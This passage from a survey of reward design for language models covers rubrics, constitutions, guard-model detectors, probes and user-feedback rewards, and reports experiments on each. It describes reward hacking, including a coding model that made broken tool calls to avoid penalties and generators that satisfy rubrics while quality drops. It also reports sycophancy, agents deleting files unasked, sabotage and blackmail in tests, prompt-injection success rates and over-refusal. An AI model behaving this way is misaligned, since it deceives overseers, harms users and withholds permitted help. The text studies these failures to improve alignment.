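By 2026, many researchers were using "rubric" to mean a list of criteria that a grader checks one by one. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) describe constitutions and rubrics as the same kind of object, differing in generality. A constitution applies to every prompt, whereas a rubric can be written for a single prompt. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the scores on the criteria.

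The grader's discretion depends on how a criterion is worded. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a criterion that asks for a "scientifically accurate explanation" of why water expands when it freezes with one that asks whether the answer mentions hydrogen bonding. The grader needs to know the science to apply the first but can check the second by reading the answer. Similarly, "the answer is respectful" leaves nearly everything to the grader's judgment, far more than "the answer does not blame the user for asking" does.

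Zhang and colleagues found that broad prompts lead to vague criteria, so they rewrote the prompts as specific scenarios before writing rubrics for them. Training on the scenarios and their rubrics raised a model's score on MoReBench, a test of moral reasoning, from 50.7 to 56.6, even though the training data was about following instructions. Training on the original prompts and their rubrics raised it only to 53.1. Each figure comes from a single run.

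Rubrics are especially useful for agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as file managers and web searches. An agent can delete someone's files and then write a perfectly polite message about it, so a reward that looks only at the message will miss the harm. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, score the whole sequence of actions on four dimensions: the choice of tools, the inputs given to them, the safety of the final response, and helpfulness. Each dimension $i$ has several yes-or-no criteria $c_{ij}$, such as whether the agent called a required tool:

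$$r_i = 2\,\frac{\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,c_{ij}}{\sum_j \alpha_{ij}} - 1 \qquad\qquad R = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ and $w_i$ set the importance of each criterion and dimension. An agent that meets three of four equally weighted criteria gets $2 \times 0.75 - 1 = 0.5$ on that dimension. If the agent breaks a criterion marked as non-negotiable, the whole dimension gets a penalty score. A language model judges whether the agent refused, but ordinary code checks every other criterion, which removes a lot of potential grader error.

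GPT-5.1 wrote most of the training material, including the rubrics, for 2,353 tasks, of which 2,000 were harmful and only 118 harmless. Loye and colleagues compared their method with four others. The first used a simple rule that rewarded refusing harmful requests and using tools for harmless ones, and the second used the verdict of a guard model, which classifies outputs as safe or unsafe. The third was direct preference optimisation on pairs of high- and low-scoring outputs, and the fourth was imitation of safe examples. The table gives the average risk score on four safety tests (lower is better) and accuracy on a general test of tool use.

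| Training | Qwen3-8B: risk | Qwen3-8B: tool use | Qwen3-14B: risk | Qwen3-14B: tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 83.7 | 54.8 | 85.3 |
| Simple rule | 24.2 | 80.8 | 26.4 | 81.2 |
| Guard model | 26.0 | 79.2 | 27.7 | 82.3 |
| Preference optimisation | 37.6 | 60.7 | 11.8 | 0.2 |
| Imitation | 39.1 | 57.6 | 38.1 | 57.0 |
| RUBAS | 15.9 | 79.5 | 24.8 | 82.5 |

The model with the risk score of 11.8 could barely use tools, so its low score is no achievement. RUBAS has a clear advantage on the smaller model, but on the larger one it beats the simple rule by only 1.6 points. On a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, training with the simple rule, the guard model or preference optimisation destroyed the model's ability to use tools. RUBAS preserved it and cut risk from 37.1 to 28.2. The comparison is a little unfair to preference optimisation, because all its training pairs came from Qwen3-8B,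 whichever model was being trained.

When asked to "clear unnecessary files", the RUBAS agent checked with the user first, while most of the other agents deleted files without asking. But in one test, attacks that inserted malicious instructions into the prompt still succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter version of the RUBAS agent 78% of the time.

Another experiment shows why a safety score needs a usefulness score beside it. Removing the dimension for tool inputs raised the agent's safety score by 6.2 points but lowered its tool-use score by 3.8. When people revised a sample of the rubrics, they generally made them stricter, so GPT-5.1's versions had probably let some bad behaviour through.

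### Training on a constitution or specification

Anthropic still trains its Claude models on a constitution, but the document has changed a lot. The January 2026 version is about 20,000 words long, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, and the company uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026) reports that it gives reasons for its principles, whereas earlier versions listed standalone rules. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses, which is recognisably the 2022 method.

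Much of the constitution's influence may come from imitation rather than a reward. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes tests that give a model a chance to misbehave, for example by sabotaging a rival AI's work. Training on examples in which the assistant declined to do so reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%. Conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much data. In another experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate of blackmail in a test from 65% to 19%. In smaller-scale tests, models that started out better behaved than others stayed that way throughout later reinforcement learning.

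OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and that when two conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. A user can override the default against abusive language by asking to be roasted, but nobody can override the rule against helping to build a bomb. The Model Spec describes intended behaviour and deliberately leaves out the training recipe, so the public can't learn from it how much any reward depends on each rule.

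In tests that OpenAI released in March 2026, compliance with the Model Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI says some increase was expected because the rules had changed since it trained the older models.

Academic researchers have turned a complete constitution into an explicit reward. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution into 329 criteria, 89 of which they used in their experiments. Three open models each scored a set of outputs on these criteria and also ranked the outputs using the constitution as a guide. The researchers then fitted weights on the criteria to predict each model's rankings from its scores.

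One of the models, Google's Gemma 3 12B, favoured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) when ranking outputs, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. The fitted weight on sycophancy was therefore positive. An ordinary reward model would have absorbed this preference without anyone noticing, but here the researchers could see the weight and change it. With a strong penalty on sycophancy, the trained models' ratings of a poem depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

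Sycophancy is also hard to grade because agreement with a user may be sincere. The grader therefore compared each output with new ones written after the researchers removed the user's opinion from the prompt. Gaebler and colleagues trained their models to imitate the best of a fixed set of outputs, so it is still unclear how well these weights would work under reinforcement learning.

### When rules conflict

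*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a constitution can't settle conflicts between its own principles. When a helpful answer would be dangerous, helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness, and training resolves the conflict with a weighting hidden inside the network. This is a fair criticism of Constitutional AI. It applies less to an explicit weighted sum, where anyone with access to the weights can see the trade-off. The weights can still be bad, however, and someone has to choose the rankings that produce them.

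A weighted sum also lets a high enough score on other criteria outweigh any violation. In the earlier example, the disallowed answer loses because its helpfulness score is only 1.5. With a score of 5, its total would be 2.0, and it would beat the clean refusal. Non-negotiable criteria like those in RUBAS reduce this risk, but RUBAS still averages the penalty with the scores on the other dimensions.

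Ranking rules by authority avoids the arithmetic, but it doesn't settle conflicts between rules of equal rank. OpenAI handles some of these case by case, deciding for example that warmth does not justify white lies, but others remain. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found scenarios in which every available response broke some principle of the Model Spec, and others in which OpenAI's models interpreted the same principle in different but defensible ways.

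### What a checklist leaves out

A refusal can contain an apology, avoid judgment and encourage the person to seek help, but still sound cold. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits behaviour that is easy to break into clear propositions, and that other qualities, such as how good an essay is, are much harder to capture. They suggest using rules for specific requirements and a reward model trained on human preferences for everything else. OpenAI also doubts that explicit rules can cover everything that matters, such as communicating uncertainty well and avoiding unpleasant surprises.

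Training makes these omissions more serious, because a quality that earns no reward can decline without lowering the generator's score. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites evidence that generators learn to meet a rubric's literal criteria while the overall quality of their outputs declines. Adding criteria to the rubric helps only with faults that someone has already thought of.

### How training amplifies grader error

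Even a complete set of rules depends on a grader that applies them correctly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a grader's score $J$ into three parts:

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

A grader's score combines the output's true quality, the grader's systematic bias $B$ (for example, towards long answers), and random noise $\epsilon$. The noise tends to cancel out over many outputs, but the bias doesn't, because it always pushes scores in the same direction.

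The exact solution for the KL-penalised objective shows how strongly training can favour outputs that the grader overrates. If two outputs are equally good and the grader overrates one by 0.5, the best generator multiplies the odds of that output relative to the other by $e^{0.5/\beta}$, which is 2.7 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and 148 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A grader that is right 94% of the time on a hand-labelled sample can therefore be wrong far more often on the outputs of a trained generator.

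Bai and colleagues saw something similar in 2022. When they trained their assistant for too long, it became overly harsh or answered most provocative prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it rejected the idea and then assured the user that they were valued exactly as they were. Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, and using all 16 principles instead of one made the reward model more robust.

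## Using detectors as a source of reward

A developer can take the reward from a detector instead of having a grader apply written rules. A detector is a classifier already trained to recognize some property of a text, such as hate speech or refusal. Detectors are attractive because many already exist. Online platforms use them to moderate posts, and chatbot developers use guard models to screen prompts and outputs. But a generator trained with a detector inherits its mistakes, along with its builder's decision about what counts as a violation.

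### What a detector reports

Detectors can output a label, a probability, a category or a combination of these. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* by Qwen (2025), an AI team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a family of guard models that label each chatbot response as safe, controversial or unsafe. The models also output whether each response is a refusal and assign unsafe responses to one of eight categories of harm.

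A detector's categories can be too coarse for a particular standard. Qwen3Guard's "unethical acts" category covers hate speech, insults, stereotypes, defamation and extremism, so a developer can't use the category alone to forbid hate speech but allow a user to ask for a roast.

Qwen trained the detector on more than 1.19 million examples. People labelled some, and Qwen's own language models labelled others by vote. The team included matched pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake" to keep the detector from relying on sentence structure.

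### From a detection to a reward

The simplest reward is binary: 1 if the detector passes the output and 0 if it doesn't. This throws information away, because an output with a 51% probability of violating the standard gets the same reward as one with a 99% probability. A graded penalty keeps the information by subtracting the detector's score $s$ from another reward $r$:

$$r' = r - \lambda s$$

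$\lambda$ sets how much a violation lowers the reward. If $\lambda$ is 2, an output that scores 0.9 loses 1.8 and one that scores 0.3 loses 0.6, so the first ends up with the higher reward only if its original reward exceeded the second's by more than 1.2.

Developers can also use detectors earlier, to filter training data. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) audits four filters used to clean web text before a language model learns from it. One blocks any text that contains a word from a list of sexual words, regardless of context. Filtering reduces what the generator can imitate, but it doesn't teach it which of two outputs is better.

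A detector can help label preference pairs instead. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) simulated using a lie detector to pick out suspicious responses for a more careful labeller to check. The detector affects the reward only through the labels, so the careful labeller can overrule its false alarms but never sees the lies it misses.

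### Safety training with Qwen3Guard

Qwen tested two rewards on Qwen3-4B, a small model that can either answer directly or reason first. The guard-only reward depends on nothing but safety:

$$r_{\text{guard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer and any reasoning are safe} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A "controversial" label earns 0, just as an "unsafe" one does. The hybrid reward adds a helpfulness score $h$ from a separate reward model:

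$$r_{\text{hybrid}} = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\,h) & \text{if the answer or reasoning is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\,h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The minimum works as a cap. An unsafe answer gets −10 at best, however helpful it is, and a refusal gets −5 at best. Suppose a user asks how to get into an ex-partner's email, and the generator produces working instructions with a helpfulness score of 4, a refusal with a score of 1, and advice on recovering one's own account with a score of 2. The rewards are −10, −5 and 2. Unlike a weighted sum, the cap stops helpfulness from outweighing a violation. (Other ways to combine such signals have their own section.)

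The training prompts came from the harmful part of WildJailbreak, a public collection of dangerous requests, some of them disguised. Qwen had the model answer each prompt eight times and dropped prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, because the training algorithm learns by comparing answers to the same prompt and cannot learn from equal rewards. This left about 6,700 examples for the non-reasoning mode.

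Qwen did not use its own detector for the final test, because the trained generator might have learned to write responses that this detector rates highly. WildGuard, another guard model, judged safety and refusals, and the much larger language model Qwen3-235B separately judged safety. The table shows the results without reasoning.

| | Before training | Guard-only reward | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|
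| Safe, according to WildGuard | 64.7% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 99.7% | 86.5% |
| Refusals | 12.9% | 96.6% | 5.3% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 9.5% | 8.5% | 10.7% |

The guard-only generator became safe by refusing almost everything. The test had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones, so a safe generator should refuse most of them. But if the 96.6% refusal rate covers the whole test, the generator refused about 2,135 prompts, including at least 135 (64%) of the benign ones. Its score on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness, fell by only one point, and its scores in mathematics, coding and science hardly changed. A developer who checked only safety and general ability could have released this generator without noticing the excessive refusals.

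With the hybrid reward, the generator scored 1.9 points lower on safety, as measured by WildGuard, and almost never refused. The reward penalises every refusal, and the training data contained only harmful requests, so the generator had to learn to respond safely without refusing. That may suit some products, but it conflicts with standards such as the one behind OpenAI's rule-based rewards, which calls for a plain refusal of a request for malware. A developer with that standard would need to penalise refusals only when the request is permitted.

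The two judges also disagree about the hybrid generator. WildGuard labels 1.9% of its outputs unsafe, while Qwen3-235B labels 13.5% unsafe. Qwen3-235B was already 17 points stricter before training, so the gap doesn't prove that the generator learned to fool detectors. The judges agree about the guard-only generator because a refusal is safe under almost any standard, whereas a substantive reply to a dangerous request is more open to dispute. The reward could also explain part of the gap, because the hybrid formula penalises "unsafe" outputs and Qwen doesn't specify whether controversial ones count.

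### Whose standard the detector applies

Qwen added the controversial label because guard models and benchmarks apply different standards. A developer can run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe. Qwen reports F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations that the detector catches. On prompts from the Aegis benchmark, the largest version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The same detector can therefore score well or poorly depending on whose labels it has to match. Qwen's published averages use whichever mode did better on each benchmark, so they overstate how well the detector would perform for a developer training a generator, who has to pick one mode.

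The "controversial" label comes mostly from disagreement between models about whether an example is safe. Qwen trained some models on data with a higher share of safe examples and others on data with a higher share of unsafe ones, so that some flagged borderline content and others did not. The label therefore marks content near the edge of Qwen's own standard, which is not necessarily content that different communities disagree about.

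Guard models from different developers often disagree. Stranisci and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard, MD-Judge and Meta's Llama Guard on sentences from the web. Qwen3Guard agreed only weakly with Llama Guard (kappa 0.30) and more closely with MD-Judge (kappa 0.60). Llama Guard's categories come from Meta's usage policy. Among sentences that none of the four data filters had flagged, 69% of Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy, while 23% of Qwen3Guard's concerned politically sensitive topics. A generator trained on Llama Guard's verdicts would learn a lot about copyright, even if copyright was not a priority for its developer.

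Putting a different standard in the detector's prompt may not make the detector follow it. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested Llama Guard with Bluesky's moderation policy. Llama Guard often missed rude posts and nudity, even though the policy defined both. By contrast, Llama 4, a general-purpose model from the same family, followed the policy on targeted insults and profanity. A later section covers newer detectors that are meant to read a standard at run time.

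*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical problem that arises when a guard model's standard doesn't match the company's. If a company wants its creative assistant to offer safe suggestions but its guard model favours refusal, the guard will block requests that the company permits. Using the same guard as a source of reward would train the assistant to refuse those requests.

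### When violations are rare

Qwen trained on prompts chosen to provoke harm. Violations are much rarer in ordinary use, so even a good detector can be wrong about most of what it flags.

Suppose that 2% of a generator's outputs violate the standard, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 outputs, 200 are violations, and the detector flags 180 of these. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 acceptable outputs. Only 180 of the 670 penalties, or 27%, land on real violations. In general, this share is

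$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

where $p$ is the share of outputs that are violations, $t$ is the share of violations that the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags. With the same detector, 89% of penalties would be correct if 30% of outputs were violations, but only 3% would be if 0.2% were. The penalties thus become less accurate as training succeeds.

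Existing guard models can have higher false-alarm rates than the one in the example. Huang and colleagues tested several on users' prompts. Granite Guardian caught 89% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 8% of harmless ones, while Llama Guard 3 caught 96% and wrongly flagged 43%. If 2% of prompts were harmful, only 19% of Granite Guardian's flags and 4% of Llama Guard 3's would be correct. These rates could be quite different for a generator's outputs.

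A reward can be worth using even if most of its penalties are mistaken. If training removed every flagged output in the example, violations would fall from 200 to 20, but 490 acceptable outputs would also be lost, or 2.7 for each violation removed. That loss is justified to prevent instructions on building a weapon, but far too large to prevent mild rudeness.

If the detector reports a probability, the developer can build these costs into the threshold. Let $q$ be the probability that an output is a violation, $c_v$ the cost of letting a violation through and $c_f$ the cost of penalising an acceptable output. Penalising the output is worthwhile when

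$$q > \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_v}$$

If a missed violation is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. But $q$ has to reflect how common violations are in real outputs. A detector trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples might assign an output a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 2% of real outputs are violations, correcting for this multiplies those odds by 2/98, which lowers the probability to about 16%.

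These calculations treat all false alarms as equally harmful, which is reasonable only if they are spread fairly evenly. If all 490 were among 1,000 acceptable outputs about one religious group, strong enough training would remove about half of the generator's acceptable ways of discussing that group.

### Who bears the errors

Detectors make more mistakes about some people than others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five systems in eleven languages, using short statements that native speakers had written or checked. Some statements were implicitly hateful but contained no slurs or profanity, and others were harmless but resembled hate speech, for example because they quoted it to object to it. A useful detector should flag the hateful statements much more often than the harmless ones. The table shows how often two guard models flagged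 each kind.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless | Qwen3Guard 8B: hateful | PolyGuard: harmless | PolyGuard: hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 91% | 61% | 99% |
| Polish | 31% | 81% | 64% | 97% |
| Mandarin | 23% | 76% | 61% | 94% |
| Arabic | 29% | 37% | 69% | 84% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 23% | 57% | 60% |

In romanised Hindi, both detectors flagged hateful statements only about three percentage points more often than harmless ones. A reward based on either would teach a generator almost nothing about implicit hate in that language and would still penalise plenty of harmless text. On average across nine of the languages, Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version was much better than its 0.6-billion-parameter version at telling hateful statements from harmless ones, but in Arabic and romanised Hindi it was hardly any better.

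The harmless statements were deliberately difficult, so false alarms should be rarer on ordinary text. Sabadin and colleagues also tested the guard models outside their intended task, which is to judge requests to a chatbot. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety systems. Even so, the contrast between languages is striking, and Qwen's own tests show little of it. On a multilingual benchmark of toxic prompts, the largest version of Qwen3Guard had F1 scores of 92.1 in English and 88.4 in Arabic.

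Stricter settings cause more false alarms. When Sabadin and colleagues treated the smallest Qwen3Guard model's "controversial" label as unsafe, the model flagged 78–85% of the harmless statements in ten languages. Qwen's guard-only reward also treats controversial content as unsafe, though it uses a larger version of the detector. A generator trained on such a reward could learn to avoid quoting hate speech, even to criticise it.

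Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, found serious problems with guard models in ten African languages, using prompts about local situations that native speakers had labelled. Nearly half of the models had an F1 score of 53.1 or less on the basic task of judging whether a prompt was safe. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while most others tended to flag harmless ones, so switching detectors may only change which kind of error a language's speakers face.

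An existing multilingual refusal detector also performed poorly, scoring below 70, whereas one that Azime and colleagues trained on their own data scored above 90. This matters for rewards like Qwen's hybrid, which depend on recognising refusals. Chatbots in these languages often failed to help with harmful requests simply because their replies were garbled or incomplete. A reward that checks only for harmful content would count such replies as successes.

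A detector's accuracy can also depend on the dialect of the text. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested text filters that screen prompts for image generators. Rewriting prompts in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) made one filter, LatentGuard, 18.75 percentage points more likely to flag them, while a similar amount of random typos made almost no difference. Rewriting them in Indian English also had almost no effect, so unfamiliar grammar alone doesn't explain the result. Another filter, OMod, instead became slightly less likely to catch toxic prompts when they were in AAVE.

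Combining a detector with an ordinary reward model may not correct the detector's bias. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American Language and often scored it below mainstream English. The helpfulness score in a hybrid reward could therefore add to the detector's bias.

Just mentioning a group can raise the risk that a detector flags a sentence. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, Llama Guard flagged 38% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 22% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Qwen3Guard flagged 68% and 44%, respectively. These rates are high partly because every sentence had already triggered at least one of the four data filters.

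In the most extreme result, Llama Guard flagged 96% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, compared with 26% for other regions. But the list of sexual words flagged 99% of the same sentences, so Llama Guard may have flagged them for sexual content instead of the region. Two linguistics students who reviewed 500 sentences would have kept 91% of those that a guard model had flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems gave different results, so the students might have kept a smaller share in a random sample.

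### Detectors that read activations

All the detectors described so far read text. A probe is a small classifier that instead reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The probe can be very simple because the large model has already done most of the interpretation.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, used a probe to correct a reward model that favoured agreement with the user. They trained the probe on the reward model's activations for sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers, then subtracted its score, scaled by $\lambda$, from the reward as a graded penalty. They set $\lambda$ so that, across different answers to the same prompt, the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the original reward.

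Papadatos and Freedman tested the new reward with best-of-n selection, using up to 32 chatbot comments on each of 300 poems. Choosing from more comments made the selected comment depend more on whether the user claimed to like the poem under the original reward, but less when the penalty was added. They only selected among outputs, so their experiment doesn't show how well the penalty would work when a generator trains on it.

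In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a generator, Google's Gemma 3 12B, to make fewer false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, first labelled claims as supported or false, and the researchers trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict those labels. During training, a probe picked out doubtful claims, and Gemma then kept, retracted or corrected each one. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and two further scores rewarded clear, relevant writing. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about \$3,800, compared with an estimated \$344,000 using Gemini.

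Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer false claims, but most of that reduction required the probes to keep running after training. Inserting corrections while Gemma was still writing accounted for 35 points, because Gemma then made fewer mistakes in the rest of the answer. Another 13 came from false claims that the corrections and retractions resolved. Only 10 came from the trained generator working alone. Gemma made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so it didn't achieve this gain by saying less. Gemini also graded the final answers, so any mistakes it tends to make could affect both the training and the test.

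A generator trained against a detector can learn to evade it instead of complying, although Cundy and Gleave found this less likely when the detector was accurate and the KL penalty was strong. To reduce the risk, Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so that training couldn't change how the copy represented a given text. They concluded that the safeguard had worked in their experiment but might fail with more training.

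## Learning from users after release

Once a system is in use, developers can turn users' reactions to its outputs into a reward. User feedback costs little to collect and comes from far more people than any company could hire as annotators. But users judge whether an answer pleased them, and an answer can do that without meeting an ethical standard. For example, someone who asks for a cruel joke about a colleague may rate it highly, and the feedback won't include the colleague's view.

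### What the signals mean

Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgment, such as a thumbs-up or a complaint. Developers infer implicit feedback from users' behaviour, such as copying an answer or leaving. Most signals have more than one plausible explanation.

| Signal | Usual interpretation | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | The answer was good | It flattered the user |
| Thumbs down | Something went wrong | The generator correctly refused |
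| Choice between two answers | The chosen one is better | Both were unacceptable |
| Complaint | The answer had a fault | The user wants a rule dropped |
| Rephrased question | The answer missed the point | The user is trying to get round a refusal |
| Leaving | The user gave up | The user got what they needed |

Clear signals are also rare. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users put a heart, or "love reaction", on only about 0.1% of the company's chatbot messages.

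### From raw logs to a reward

A developer first has to choose a user signal to learn from. Han and colleagues chose love reactions partly because these reactions predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. This ties the reward to a commercial goal, and people may keep returning to a chatbot that breaks its developer's ethical standard.

The Meta team noticed that its reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals because users rarely gave them hearts. Filtering out unsafe examples with a classifier barely helped, so the team kept them and relied on a separate safety reward.

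Discarding data can also create problems. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor updates its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. The reward depends on users' reactions, such as whether they keep the model's edits. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a file reader. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. A chatbot developer who discards every conversation without a clear reaction could similarly encourage answers that nobody reacts to.

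Logs also contain private matters. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, note that companies can collect implicit feedback passively, so users may not realise they are giving any. Explicit ratings can also affect users' privacy. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, say that Anthropic keeps rated Claude conversations longer than ordinary ones. Developers can remove names before training, but a detailed account of a divorce may still identify someone.

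### Correcting for who responds

Silence doesn't mean disapproval. Wang and colleagues treat an observed reaction, such as copying an answer, as the product of two hidden variables:

$$Y = Y^* \cdot T$$

$Y^*$ is 1 if the user liked the answer, and $T$ is 1 if the user was going to act on their opinion. The user copies the answer only if both are 1. If the probability of liking it is $p$ and the probability of acting is $t$, the probability that a user liked an answer they did not copy is

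$$\frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

Suppose 60% of users like a factual answer and 80% of those copy it, while 90% like a comforting reply and only 10% of those copy it. The copy rates are then 48% and 9%, so a reward model that treats not copying as disapproval will score the factual answer higher, even though 89% of the users who didn't copy the comforting reply liked it.

Wang and colleagues train one model to estimate $p$ and another to estimate $t$, using each model's estimates to improve the other. They tested the method by hiding labels in existing datasets to simulate missing reactions. On PKU-SafeRLHF, its scores explained 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 55% when silence counted as disapproval. Real logs may be harder because a copy rate of 9% could mean that users approve 90% of the time and act on 10% of those occasions, or that they approve 10% of the time and act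 on 90% of them. The proof that the method is unbiased also assumes that its estimates of the hidden variables are correct.

Some people also rate much more often than others. If 1,000 enthusiasts rate 10% of the time and 9,000 other users rate 1% of the time, the enthusiasts make up a tenth of the users but supply 53% of the ratings. Giving each of the other users' ratings ten times the weight corrects for this, provided that the people who rate resemble those in their group who don't. Asking randomly chosen users for ratings would reduce the imbalance in the ratings collected, though some would still ignore the request.

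### Fitting and weighting the reward

Han and colleagues trained a classifier on a million messages to predict whether a message would receive a love reaction (a heart). Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the classifier's average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of love reactions, but it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

The team then trained three generators with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights on love reactions. It tested them on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

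| Weight on love reactions | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The generators became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often leave a love reaction at the end of a conversation, so saying goodbye earned reward, and the version with the highest weight on love reactions sometimes said it in every message. Safety scores fell in both versions trained on love reactions. The 28% gain was only 28 more love reactions per 100,000 messages, too few to justify the loss of helpfulness. The next section covers more formal ways to weight such signals.

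### WildReward: feedback from ordinary replies

Users also reveal what they think of an answer in their next message, for example by correcting an error. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on such replies from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In a sample of 10,000 replies, about 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

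The open model gpt-oss-120b sorted users' replies into five levels: rejection, correction of an error, unclear, positive engagement and clear satisfaction. Peng and colleagues then counted an unclear reply as positive if a user had praised an answer to a similar question within two turns, which added about 12,300 positive examples. They also had gpt-oss-120b look for users who had complained about a justified refusal, which led to 572 corrections. Dropping the remaining unclear replies left about 186,000 examples.

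The reward model learns from single answers instead of preference pairs. The four remaining levels become labels $y$ from 1 (rejection) to 4 (satisfaction), and the model estimates the probability that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. For an input $x$, which contains the conversation and the answer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Bigl[\mathbb{1}(y>k)\log P(y>k\mid x) + \mathbb{1}(y\le k)\log\bigl(1-P(y>k\mid x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

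where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The reward is the expected label:

$$R(x) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(y>k\mid x)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the reward is 2.8. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this number has a fixed meaning, although it measures satisfaction rather than acceptability.

On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore superficial features such as style and length, the 8-billion-parameter version chose the better answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On RewardBench, a more general test, it scored 86.0%, behind seven of those eight models. Peng and colleagues used it to choose preference pairs for training Llama 3.1 8B, which raised that model's score on Arena-Hard from 55.7 to 63.5. They did not try reinforcement learning, which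 might have exposed more of the reward model's errors.

The 572 corrections made up only 0.3% of the data but had a huge effect on the 4-billion-parameter version:

| Training data | Prefers refusal when the request is harmful | Prefers the helpful answer when the request is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| With corrections | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without corrections | 28.5% | 97.0% |

Peng and colleagues emphasise the improvement on harmful requests, but accuracy on harmless ones fell by 25 points. A generator trained on the corrected version could easily learn to refuse harmless requests.

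Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model may have inherited biases from its real-world data, and that they used only English and Chinese conversations. The grader adds its own bias, because its instructions allowed it to judge the answer's quality itself when the user's reply was unclear. Some of the "user feedback" is therefore the grader's opinion.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

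The best-known failure of training on user ratings was an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, telling one who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

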